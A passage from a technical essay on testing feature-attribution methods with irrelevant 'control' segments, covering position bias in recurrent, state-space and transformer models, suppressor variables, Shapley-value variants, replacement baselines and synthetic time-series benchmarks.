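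Ismail and colleagues also measure the distance between the map and a reference with 1 inside the box and 0 outside, divided by the size of the box. A blank map scores 1, and a map of small values scores above 1 only if more of its importance lies outside the box than inside. The max-pooling network's map for the early box scored 1.006, so it was almost blank, and most of the importance it did show was outside the box.

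One possible reason is saturation. If an LSTM has stored a strong signal, tanh(c) is close to 1 or −1, where its slope is almost zero. Changing any single value in the box then has little effect on the output, although the box as a whole determines it. Gradient saliency failed in the same way for the classifier in the first section that stopped responding to x₁. Replacing the whole box with noise would have shown how much the network relied on it.

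Maini and colleagues' results on text make the max-pooling map look even stranger. Their pooled networks had gradients of nearly the same size at every position, although the researchers measured them at the hidden states and early in training. The word-replacement test peaked at the relevant text when they surrounded it with irrelevant sentences.

A follow-up paper, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021), presents a training procedure that removed the late bias without changing the network's design. The procedure masks the features with the smallest gradients during training and penalises the network if its output changes. In a repeat of the box experiment, an ordinarily trained LSTM had the usual late bias, while one trained this way showed importance in the box wherever it was. The design and explanation method were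 the same for both, so the difference must come from what the networks learned.

The procedure doesn't fix LSTMs' attribution maps in general. On ten other synthetic datasets, the LSTMs were 99–100% accurate, but the precision of their gradient maps (the extent to which high scores fall on informative features) averaged 0.113 below that of random scores. With the new training, it averaged 0.119 below. For integrated gradients, the new training reduced the shortfall from 0.083 to 0.024.

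### Does input-cell attention repair the LSTM?

The stage that input-cell attention adds in front of the LSTM averages the readings so far. If X_t holds all the readings up to step t, the stage computes

A_t = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁ X_tᵀ)) and M_t = A_t X_t.

Each row of A_t is a set of weights that add up to 1, and each row of M_t is one of the averages.

In the one-number network, the simplest version replaces x_t with the plain average of all readings up to step t. With f still at 0.9, the last ten readings' share of the gradient drops from 66% to 9%, and the first ten readings' share rises from 1% to 28%. The network's state still decays as fast as before, but the first reading is now part of the input at every step.

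A NeurIPS reviewer's main objection was that the design was an attention mechanism followed by an ordinary LSTM, and that the better maps came from attention in the last few steps while the LSTM's own gradient still vanished. In their published reply, the researchers described a network with attention at only the last 10 steps. Its saliency on the middle box still vanished, so they concluded that attention has to act at every step. According to the paper's supplement, importance reached further back than in a plain LSTM before it faded.

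The reviewer remained unconvinced and suggested that the LSTM may have reacted badly to the sudden switch from raw readings to averages. The one-number network is another reason for doubt. Plain averaging over the last ten steps alone would give every early reading a gradient of at least 0.15, so a short route to the output should have been enough. The trained attention may have put little weight on the box, or the network may never have learned the task. The researchers show a map for this network but not its accuracy, so it's hard to tell.

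Another reviewer asked how the learned forget gates differ between networks with and without attention. That comparison would have tested the objection more directly, but the published paper doesn't report it. The objection that the design bypasses the recurrence therefore remains the more plausible explanation. This may not matter to someone who only wants a classifier with a readable map, but the result is not evidence that a recurrent network's own memory has improved.

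### State-space models and transformers

State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks. They update their memory by h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) plus a term for the new input. The entries of A_t are usually between 0 and 1, so A_t acts as a forget gate. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that an input's influence on a later output of such a layer falls at least exponentially with the distance between them. They measured exponential decay in Mamba, a well-known state-space model, before and throughout training.

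The researchers also tested directly how much the models relied on parts of the input by corrupting those parts. The models classified small photographs as sequences of 1,024 pixels, and the researchers put random noise into either the first or the last 32 pixels.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | First 32 corrupted | Last 32 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

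There are ten classes, so Mamba's performance fell almost to chance. The edge of a photograph seldom shows what the photograph is of, and one edge is unlikely to be so much more informative than the other. Mamba did depend on the end of the sequence, so an attribution that gave those pixels high scores would be correct. Noise is an unusual input, though, so the drop may exaggerate how much Mamba relied on the pixels' content.

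Mamba can also retain information from early in a sequence, however. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Mamba language models lists of facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked about one of them. Recall was best at the start and end of the list. A small set of channels kept most of their early content. Disrupting these channels sharply reduced recall of the first fact, while disrupting the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect. This fits the theorem of Wang and colleagues, in which the decay rate depends on the slowest-forgetting channel. Random words between the list and the question lowered recall everywhere, especially for recent facts. Meaningless filler at the end of a sequence can therefore change what a model can use from earlier in the sequence.

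A transformer has no chain of updates along the sequence, but it can still favour some positions. In a causal transformer, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) separate three influences in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. The causal restriction favours early tokens, because they feed into everything that follows. Residual connections, which carry each position's content past the attention layers unchanged, favour late tokens, as do position encodings that give nearby tokens more weight. In trained language models, the gradient was often high at both ends of the sequence and low in the middle. The researchers checked the comparison by blanking out tokens, which doesn't use gradients.

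*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) finds this U-shape in models with random weights, including a sharp spike at the final token. An untrained network has not learned which tokens matter, so the shape must come from its design. The overall U persisted in a trained version of the same model. These are language models that predict the next token, and a time-series transformer without the causal restriction could behave quite differently.

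Position bias can come from the attribution method as well as the model. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two text classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on strings of 20 tokens with random labels. Nothing in the input predicted the label, so the whole input served as a negative control. They counted how often the highest-scoring token fell at each position. In BERT, position bias appeared mostly towards the end. In ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first token, while integrated gradients spread the highest scores much more evenly across positions. The two methods gave different results for the same network, so at least part of the bias came from the methods.

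### Padding and other irrelevant text at the end

Adding an irrelevant segment can also stop a network from learning. In *Effects of padding on LSTMs and CNNs*, Reddy and Reddy (2019) trained networks to tell positive tweets from negative ones, padding every tweet with zeros to a length of 93 words. The LSTM was 80.3% accurate when the zeros came before the words, but when they came after, it was 50.1% accurate on the test tweets and no better on the training tweets. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns and doesn't carry memory along the sequence, was about 75% accurate either way. In the one-number network with f = 0.9, 83 zeros after a ten-word tweet would shrink the gradient for its last word to 0.00016.

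Maini and colleagues got a similar result with real text. They trained on 10,000 film reviews after adding random Wikipedia sentences, which made up two-thirds of each example. When these sentences came before the review, the bidirectional LSTM reached 85.9% accuracy, close to its 86.6% on unaltered reviews. When the sentences surrounded the review, its accuracy fell to 50.3%, while max pooling still reached 86.0%. A saliency map of the failed LSTM might well highlight the Wikipedia sentences, but that would be no reason to distrust the map, since the network had never learned to use the review.

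### Where to put the control

The one-number network treats readings differently only because of their position, so its gradients show what a control segment would score from position alone. The table gives the share of the total gradient that falls on a ten-step segment at the start, middle (steps 20–29) or end of a 48-step sequence. If the gradient were spread evenly, each segment would get 20.8%.

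| Network | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 66% |
| f = 0.99 | 17% | 21% | 25% |
| f = 0.9, fed the average of readings so far | 28% | 23% | 9% |

A control segment at the end of the sequence is a hard test for a network with short memory and an easy one for a network that keeps averaging over the past. Moving the segment to the start would reverse the ranking. For a bidirectional LSTM, the ends are hard and the middle is easy, as is probably true for many causal transformers. No single position is fair to all these networks, so a comparison between them should test controls at several positions.

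Retraining the network for each position is simple but means comparing networks that may have learned different things. A tester can instead train one network on recordings with the segment in random places, then compare its scores by position. This also prevents the network from learning that a fixed stretch is always empty. With brain scans, the tester would have to avoid taking rest segments from the seconds after each task, because they would still contain the delayed blood response after being moved.

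Accuracy also needs checking at every position, because the LSTMs did so badly when padding followed the tweets. It would also help to move a short informative segment through the same positions as a positive control. If an LSTM's map assigns almost no importance to a rest period at the start, that is weak evidence that the map is correct when a segment of the task would have scored just as low there.

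## What it means for a segment to be irrelevant

If a classifier trained on the rest period alone performs at chance, the rest period probably carries no information about the label by itself. A model that receives the whole recording may still need it as a baseline for interpreting the other segments, just as a cook needs the weight of the empty bowl to work out how much flour is in it.

"Irrelevant" can mean at least three things here:

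- A segment is label-irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the label when looked at alone.
- It is conditionally irrelevant if it is independent of the label once the other readings are known. Adding it then can't improve the best possible prediction.
- It is model-irrelevant if changing it never changes the output of the particular model being explained.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines all three formally, along with versions based on prediction error and on causation. Training a classifier on the segment alone tests only label-irrelevance, which implies neither of the other two.

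### Rest as a baseline

Suppose each recording has one task reading, x₁, and one rest reading, x₂:

x₁ = y + b and x₂ = b + e.

Here y is the label written as a number, such as the difficulty of a memory task. The person's baseline signal that day, b, shifts both readings equally, and e is noise that affects only the rest reading. All three are independent and average zero, with variances of 1 for y, 1 for b and 0.25 for e.

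The rest reading contains no trace of y, so nobody could predict the label from it. But it does contain b, which is what makes the task reading hard to interpret. The best linear predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to satisfy

2w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 1.25w₂ = 0.

The numbers on the left are the variances and covariance of the two readings, and those on the right are the readings' covariances with the label. The solution is w₁ = 0.833 and w₂ = −0.667. With the task reading alone, the best predictor is 0.5x₁, which explains 50% of the variance in y. The two readings together explain 83%.

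Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Gradient saliency gives it 44% of the total importance (0.667 out of 1.5). Weight times reading gives it 39%, if we measure each reading's contribution by its standard deviation. A faithful attribution has to show that the model uses rest as a baseline, and the model is correct to do so. A tester who had confirmed chance accuracy on the rest period might mistake this importance for a failure.

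*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) brought this problem to the attention of brain researchers. One of its examples closely resembles the control-segment test. A classifier has to separate brain activity evoked by a stimulus from baseline activity, using one measurement from before the stimulus and one from after it. The difference between the two measurements should be informative, so the classifier may give both a large weight. Someone who takes a large weight as a sign of information would wrongly conclude that the interval before the stimulus contains information about the class.

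The uninformative input can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier weights channel 2 twice as heavily as channel 1. Its output correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. So looking only at the top-ranked inputs doesn't filter out suppressors.

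Label-irrelevance can also hide an interaction. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips and a label that records whether they differ. Each flip alone is independent of the label, but together they determine it.

Different combinations of the three properties can occur:

| Case | Informative alone? | Informative given the task reading? | Affects the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
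| The best model uses rest as a baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model uses only the task reading, with the same data | No | Yes | No |
| The rest reading duplicates the task reading, and the model averages the two | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rest is unrelated noise, and training leaves a small weight on it | No | No | Yes |

A negative control is meant to create the last case. If an attribution gives a lot of importance to unrelated noise, either the method has exaggerated the noise's importance or the model has learned an accidental pattern.

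To check for conditional irrelevance, a tester can train the same network with and without the rest period. If accuracy is clearly higher when the rest period is included, rest helps, regardless of how well a classifier trained on rest alone performs. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence that rest is irrelevant, because the network may have failed to learn a useful baseline from it.

The tester can also make the segment conditionally irrelevant by replacing each recording's rest period, before training, with that of a randomly chosen other person. The rest period then keeps the same sensors and typical noise but loses its connection to the recording's baseline. In the example, the best weights become 0.5 and 0, so using the rest reading no longer improves the model's predictions. The join between the two people's data may look unnatural, but it carries no information about the label as long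 as the tester ignores the label when choosing the other person.

### Storing information in blank patches

A network can also use an empty region for a legitimate purpose unrelated to its content. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that large trained models develop a few tokens with unusually large values, mostly at patches of plain background. These tokens held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens, and more about the image as a whole. The models had apparently learned to store global information at positions where little local information would be lost. When the researchers added spare tokens with no image content, called registers, the unusually large values disappeared from the patches and the attention maps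 became cleaner. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that an extra blank token can serve the same purpose without retraining.

Language models similarly often direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) calls these tokens attention sinks. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so weight that isn't useful elsewhere still has to go to some token. Dropping the first tokens from the model's memory during long texts made its predictions collapse, but replacing them with line breaks did little harm.

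A time-series transformer could use a rest period in the same way. High attention on the rest period would then correctly show where some of the computation happens, but it wouldn't be evidence that the rest readings matter. Replacing the rest period with another person's would barely change the output, while deleting those time steps might change it a lot. Anyone testing attention weights, or attributions to a hidden layer, should therefore try both replacement and deletion.

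### Should a suppressor get zero importance?

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their collaborators argue that an explanation is misleading if it highlights a suppressor. Their 2024 paper, *Explainable AI needs formalization*, proposes a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method may give importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the label. By this standard, every attribution that shows a model using rest as a baseline is wrong.

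Their argument starts from how people use explanations. A radiologist who sees a cancer classifier highlight healthy tissue may reject a good classifier. A scientist may spend months studying a highlighted gene, and a doctor may try to treat a patient by changing a highlighted variable. All of them assume that a highlighted input has some connection to the outcome. This assumption can be wrong even when the model is good. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would adjust for age. An attribution would then highlight age, and a doctor might mistake it for a risk factor.

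*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common methods give a suppressor when they explain the best possible classifier. In the paper's data, the first input is the label (1 or −1) plus noise. The second input, the suppressor, is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first.

| Method | Suppressor's score |
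|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Not zero |
| LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input | Not zero |
| SHAP, a family of Shapley-value methods | Not zero |
| Counterfactuals, which seek the smallest change that flips the decision | The change includes the suppressor |
| Error added by setting the input to zero | Not zero |
| Error added by shuffling the input across examples | Exactly twice the error from zeroing |
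| Pattern, the covariance of the input with the model's output | Zero |
| FIRM, the variability of the average output at each value of the input | Zero |

The methods that give zero all use the statistics of the data as well as the model. The usual tests of faithfulness remove highly ranked inputs and measure how much worse the model performs. Removing a suppressor makes a good model worse, so a method scores better on these tests if it highlights the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues see this as a flaw in the tests, but it is a flaw only if the explanation was supposed to be about the label.

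The derivations cover two inputs and a linear classifier, but nonlinear models have the same problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with three inputs (s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d) and a label that depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. A good classifier uses the third input to remove d from the other two. Gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP all gave the third input substantial importance. PatternLocal, the paper's own method, applies the Pattern idea to a neighbourhood around each input and gave the third input almost none.

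The meaning of "using" a suppressor is also debatable. In the rest example, if the person's baseline b goes up by 1, both readings go up by 1 and the model's output rises by only 0.167. If the rest reading alone goes up by 1, the output falls by 0.667. The model's strong response to the rest reading keeps its response to the baseline weak. Haufe and colleagues point out that this could matter in hiring. A model with a large weight on sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another input.

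### True to the model or true to the data

Others hold that an attribution should describe the model, including whatever it does with suppressors. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses the choice for Shapley values. Computing them requires the model's output when only some inputs are known, so the unknown inputs have to be filled in. The interventional version draws the unknown values independently of the known inputs, which can produce unrealistic combinations, while the observational version draws values that are likely given the known inputs. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also points out that Shapley values differ in how they refer to the model and the training data, even though the underlying formula is unique.

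Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. The interventional version correctly gave it zero importance, while the observational version gave it some because it correlates with the model's inputs.

They think the right choice depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to. In a test on real loan data, changing the inputs that the interventional version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk much faster than changing those the observational version ranked highest. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any particular model. In a simulation with 40 relevant genes among 1,000, the observational version found more of them. Even so, they recommend being true to the model for most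 uses of explainable AI.

The observational version is a poor choice for the control-segment test. The model 0.5x₁ from the rest example ignores the rest reading, x₂. But x₂ shares the baseline b with x₁, so knowing x₂ changes the expected value of x₁ and therefore the expected output. If the readings are normally distributed, the rest reading's observational Shapley value is 0.2x₂, and it gets about 27% of the total importance by the same standard-deviation measure. The model therefore fails the test, although it should pass under either side's definition because it ignores the rest period and the label is unrelated to that period.

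Being true to the data in this sense is therefore different from satisfying the statistical association property, although both ideas refer to the data. Some methods work without access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), for example, estimates importance from only the inputs and predictions. A high score on a rest period from such a method can't show that the model responds to that period.

Pattern has a similar weakness. For the best model in the rest example, the covariance between the rest reading and the output is 0.833 − 0.667 × 1.25 = 0, as intended. For the model that ignores rest, that covariance is 0.5, compared with 1 for the task reading, so Pattern gives the ignored segment a third of the importance. Pattern gives a suppressor zero only when the model has removed the suppressor's influence from the output. Haufe and colleagues say that methods of this kind satisfy their property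 only under certain conditions.

One-at-a-time measures of association avoid suppressors more reliably, but Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that they miss information found only in combinations of inputs, as with the coin flips. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their simplified formula, an average breakfast adds 24 points to the reading and diabetes adds 40. Under standard Shapley values, a large breakfast appears to make diabetes less likely, because the breakfast accounts for some of the glucose and a high reading is then weaker evidence of disease.

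Their remedy is to treat the other inputs as if someone had set them from outside. A glucose value that an experimenter has fixed no longer needs an explanation, so breakfast gets zero importance. This requires a diagram of what causes what. For a brain scan, the tester would have to specify that neither the task nor the label affects the rest period. The method would then give the rest period zero importance because of that assumption, so the result would not show whether the method works.

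The case for being true to the model is stronger when testing an attribution method. Suppose a network has overfitted to noise in the rest period. The statistical association property requires a score of zero for that noise, because it has no connection to the label. A method that met this requirement would pass every control but fail to reveal the network's mistake. Gjølbye and colleagues face the same tension in their own method, and fit it to the model's behaviour because using the true label "would explain the task, not the model".

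Haufe and Wilming's warning still matters to anyone who reads the resulting map. The 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues contrasts a surgeon, who needs to know where a brain function is located, with the designer of a brain-computer interface, who only needs accurate predictions. A faithful map of the interface's classifier would be dangerous for the surgeon to rely on. Haufe and colleagues have more recently acknowledged that no single explanation can serve everybody, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses.

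### How common are suppressors?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, suspected that the 2013 examples were unusually bad cases because their signals were weak. They took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes inside one patient's skull and divided it into trials of two pretend conditions. They then added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in one condition and trained linear classifiers. Channels without the signal seldom ranked among the top ten by weight, and did so mainly when the signal was weak.

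This is reassuring, but the researchers had already subtracted each trial's pre-stimulus baseline, as is standard for such recordings. A baseline segment is therefore less useful to a classifier trained on this data than to one trained on raw readings. The result also depends on the noise in a single patient's recording. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject suppressors in simulated data, but it says that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

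Some researchers now avoid interpreting classifier weights directly. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, a study of imagined hand movements, instead interprets the scalp pattern associated with each filter, because the filter's weights may reflect noise it removes as well as activity related to the task.

For rest periods, subtracting the baseline before training is an easy precaution. It removes much of the legitimate use a model could make of the control segment, so a high score is easier to interpret. But it can also spread noise from the rest period into the task readings, so the tester should take the baseline from a different stretch of rest than the control segment.

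### What a score of zero means

Raskutti and colleagues sort methods by the kind of irrelevance that a zero represents. They ask whether an irrelevant input always gets zero, and whether a zero proves that the input is irrelevant. These are some of their results, for exact scores without sampling error:

| Score | Always zero if | Does zero prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | The segment is label-irrelevant | No, a curved relationship can have zero correlation |
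| Mutual information with the label | The segment is label-irrelevant | Yes |
| Extra error of the best model without the segment | The segment can't reduce the error of this type of model | Yes |
| Gradient saliency | The output doesn't respond to small changes in the segment | Not for larger changes |
| Integrated gradients | The output ignores the segment on the path from the baseline | No, positive and negative slopes can cancel |

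Cancellation can occur even in a simple model. If a model computes x₅ − x₅², its output is 0 at both the baseline x₅ = 0 and x₅ = 1, so integrated gradients assigns no importance to a reading of 1. Yet changing that reading to 0.5 would raise the output to 0.25.

For a negative control, high scores are more informative than zeros. Integrated gradients satisfies the Dummy axiom from the first section, so a nonzero score proves that the output responds to the segment somewhere along the path. If a rest period fails the control under this method, the model responds to it, though how much and why remain open. A nonzero score from observational Shapley values or Pattern doesn't prove this, as the example of the model that ignores rest showed.

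The problem with Shapley values based on prediction error is that they can credit an input that adds nothing to the others, because they average its contribution over every possible set of the other inputs. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which each input is a noisy copy of the one before and only the last affects the label directly. The first input is useless once the last is known, but it gets credit for the sets in which the last is missing. A rest period with a weak trace of the task signal would get credit too, even if it added no information to the task readings.

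A segment can also score low because the model is confident. In a test on handwritten digits, Raskutti and colleagues found that gradient saliency was close to zero across the whole image when the model was most certain of its answer and its output had saturated. If this happened with a recording, a control segment would have a tiny absolute score, but so would every other segment. Comparing each segment's share of the total score avoids mistaking this effect for irrelevance, although shares can be unstable when the total is close to zero.

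### Passes that cost nothing

Some attribution methods automatically pass a control that uses a segment of zeros, such as padding. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both contain the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is zero for such a segment when the baseline is zero. The first section's classifier gives the final rest reading a weight of 2. If that reading is 0, S is 4 and the classifier outputs "memory". The reading's score is 0, but changing the reading to −3 lowers S to −2 and changes the output to "gambling".

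Padding with the average value instead of zero doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues show that for a linear model, an input's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from its average. An input at its average therefore has a Shapley value of zero, however large its weight. In data standardised to average zero, the two kinds of padding are identical.

An explanation can partly pass a test on real rest periods for the same reason. If a model gives equal weight to all 48 steps of a recording, and the ten rest readings are a third as large as the task readings, gradient times input gives the rest period 8% of the importance, although it makes up 20.8% of the recording. The low score fairly describes how much these readings contributed, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned to ignore rest.

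This can also make one method look better than another. In the digit experiment of Raskutti and colleagues, gradient times input produced cleaner maps than gradient saliency because multiplying by the input reduced the scores of pixels close to zero, the value of the black background. Someone who used the background as a negative control would prefer gradient times input, but the multiplication would give it the same advantage even if the model relied on the background.

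Gradient saliency doesn't multiply by the input value, so computing both scores is useful. If a quiet segment scores low on gradient times input but high on saliency, the low score may only reflect small readings. A tester can also change the baseline, for example by averaging integrated gradients over baselines from many real recordings. A segment of zeros then gets a nonzero score if the model responds to the difference between zeros and ordinary rest.

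### What to put in place of a removed segment

Occlusion raises the same issue, because it has to replace the segment with something. In the rest example, the damage to the best model depends heavily on the choice:

| Replacement for the rest reading | Explained variance | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | |
| Best guess from the task reading, 0.5x₁ | 50% | 33 points |
| The average, 0 | 28% | 56 points |
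| Another person's rest reading | −28% | 111 points |

A negative score means that the model does worse than always guessing the average label. Using another person's rest reading lowers the score so much because the model subtracts that person's baseline and leaves the correct one in place. The drop is twice as large as with the average rest reading, the same ratio that Wilming and colleagues derived for shuffling and zeroing.

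The kind of irrelevance the test measures also depends on what replaces the rest reading. When the replacement is the best guess of the rest reading from the task reading, the model does exactly as well as the best model without a rest reading, so the fall of 33 points measures what rest adds to the task reading. Substituting another person's rest period tests whether the model responds to the segment, as in the first section, but the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much information the segment carries.

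In real recordings, a replacement can also distort the model's output by looking unnatural. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) compared replacements on images, sounds and brain recordings from scalp electrodes (EEG). Zeros can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, while filling a gap from its neighbours can restore some of the information the test was supposed to remove. The paper's alternative is an algorithm that slightly alters the selected values to increase the model's error.

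The attribution method judged most faithful depended on the replacement. For the timing of EEG signals, it was integrated gradients when the replacement was zeros, gradient times input when it was interpolation, and a squared and smoothed version of the gradient when it was the altered values. The model and data were the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the choice of replacement alone.

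Part of the reason may be that each replacement resembles a particular attribution method. Setting a reading to zero changes it by its own size, so the effect on the output is roughly the gradient times the input. The altered values stay within a fixed distance of the originals, so their effect is closer to the gradient alone. In all five of the audio and EEG comparisons, the altered values favoured a method that doesn't multiply by the input. If this explanation is right, zeroing a rest period mostly repeats the test of scoring it with integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and so adds little independent confirmation.

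Hsieh and colleagues suggest checking the replacement procedure by ranking the inputs at random and comparing the damage from replacing the top of the list with the damage from replacing the bottom. The two should be equal on average because the ranking is random. A large difference shows that the procedure itself is producing apparent faithfulness. The altered values generally came closest to equality, though this doesn't prove that they measure the right thing, since a replacement that never affected the output would also pass.

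## Experiments with irrelevant segments built by hand

Researchers can't be certain that a real rest period is irrelevant, so they also test attribution methods on inputs they build themselves. The certainty this gives depends on the design. Joining text from unrelated documents only makes it likely that some passages don't matter. In a synthetic series, researchers can make a segment unrelated to the label, and a fixed pattern in every image adds no information to the rest of the image. Cutting a network's connections to a segment gives the most certainty, because the segment then can't affect the output.

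### Passages from different documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained networks on ordinary texts and tested them on hybrid documents. To make the hybrids, they shuffled the sentences of the test documents and joined them ten at a time. The network assigned each hybrid a class, and an explanation scored a hit if its highest-ranked word came from a document of that class. The researchers discarded hybrids in which no sentence came from a document of the predicted class.

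The table gives hit rates for newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The GRU is a recurrent network similar to the LSTM but simpler, and the CNN is a convolutional network that detects short phrases. DeepLight makes its maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LIMSSE, which the paper introduces, fits a linear model to the network's scores for fragments of one to six words.

| Method | LSTM | GRU | CNN |
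|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 25% | 45% | 79% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Integrated gradients | 60% | 81% | 89% |
| Occlusion of single words | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| LRP | 79% | 82% | 89% |
| LIMSSE | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| Random word | 22% | 20% | 21% |

On an ordinary LSTM, gradient saliency did barely better than choosing a random word, while LRP reached 79% on the same trained network, without any retraining. The 2019 brain-scan experiment did not include this comparison. The result suggests that the choice of gradient saliency was a large part of the problem in that experiment. It may not carry over to the LSTM used there, however, because this one read text in both directions.

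Poerner and colleagues suspect that gradient saliency did badly because it can't tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. If so, some of its misses were faithful to the network. For example, if the network labels a hybrid "medicine" although one of its sentences is about hockey, the hockey words may lower the score for medicine. They would then influence the score and should have large gradients. Poerner and colleagues also expected integrated gradients to help the LSTM by dealing with saturation, but it did no better than gradient times input. They suggest that their 50-step approximation of the integral may have been too coarse.

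The other passages in a hybrid are not strictly irrelevant, because a positive review can contain a negative sentence and a word can indicate a topic for odd reasons. The surname Kolstad appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network probably learns it as a sign of electronics. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute hit rates unreliable but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. Their argument seems right for methods that all separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, but it is less convincing for gradient saliency, which loses points for highlighting words that do influence the network but count against the class.

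Another test in the paper uses unaltered sentences. The network predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, and the explanation should pick out the verb's subject. LRP did so 86–91% of the time, depending on the network. LIMSSE, the best method on the LSTM's hybrids, did so only 62–67% of the time, about the same as always choosing the last word before the verb. LIMSSE tests the network only on short fragments, so it can't detect reliance on words further apart. For the same reason, it would be a poor choice for a network that compares a task period with a distant baseline.

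### Synthetic series with marked spans

The 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues gives a firmer guarantee because the researchers generated the background themselves. Its 70 datasets combine ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background noise. Each example is a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps. As in the 2019 box experiments, most arrangements add a constant to the informative cells for one class and subtract it for the other. The box of informative cells may sit in the middle, move between examples or cover less than 5% of the grid. In some arrangements, the class depends on the signal's position, not its sign.

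The benchmark compares ten attribution methods against random scores on four types of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which detects patterns along the time axis. The published results cover only networks with more than 95% accuracy.

Precision measures whether the cells with high scores are informative, and recall measures whether the informative cells get high scores. Ismail and colleagues also computed both measures separately for time steps and for features. A time step counts as informative if any feature carries signal at that step, and a feature counts as informative if it carries signal at any time.

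The attribution methods did better at finding informative time steps than informative features. Within an important time step, they tended to give almost every feature a high score, so recall over features was very high and precision very low. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method did. When the researchers replaced the highest-scoring cells in the LSTM's input with fresh background noise, accuracy fell no faster when the scores came from real attribution methods than when they were random.

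A rest period covers every feature, so a control segment tests only how a method assigns importance over time, which these methods did best. An attribution map of a brain scan could pass this test by giving the rest period little importance and still be wrong about which regions mattered during the task.

The benchmark also has a problem with some of its backgrounds. In one of them, each reading is 0.9 times the previous reading plus fresh noise, so subtracting 0.9 times the previous reading cancels 81% of the noise variance. At the first step of the box, the previous reading is outside the box and has no signal in it, so the subtraction keeps the whole signal. Further in, the previous reading contains the signal too, and only a tenth of it survives. The end of the box mirrors the start. For one feature with a 30-step box in the middle of the series, the best linear classifier has these weights:

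| Reading | Weight |
|---|---|
| Just before the box | −0.90 |
| First in the box | 0.91 |
| Each of the 28 between | 0.01 |
| Last in the box | 0.91 |
| Just after the box | −0.90 |

The two readings outside the box get 46% of the gradient saliency. They are suppressors, like the rest reading that serves as a baseline, and the classifier should use them. A correct map of this classifier would still score lower on precision, because the benchmark counts everything outside the box as uninformative. A network can reach 95% accuracy without the outside readings by adding up many readings inside the box, so it isn't clear how many of the trained networks used them. Plain independent noise, another of the seven backgrounds, doesn't have this problem.

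### Temporal saliency rescaling

Ismail and colleagues propose a remedy for the poor scores over features, called temporal saliency rescaling. It works on top of any attribution method.

1. Compute the ordinary attribution map.
2. Set all features at one time step to zero, recompute the map and add up the absolute changes across it. This total is the step's time relevance. Repeat for every step.
3. For each time step above a chosen threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. This gives each feature's relevance.
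4. Multiply the two numbers to get the score for a cell.

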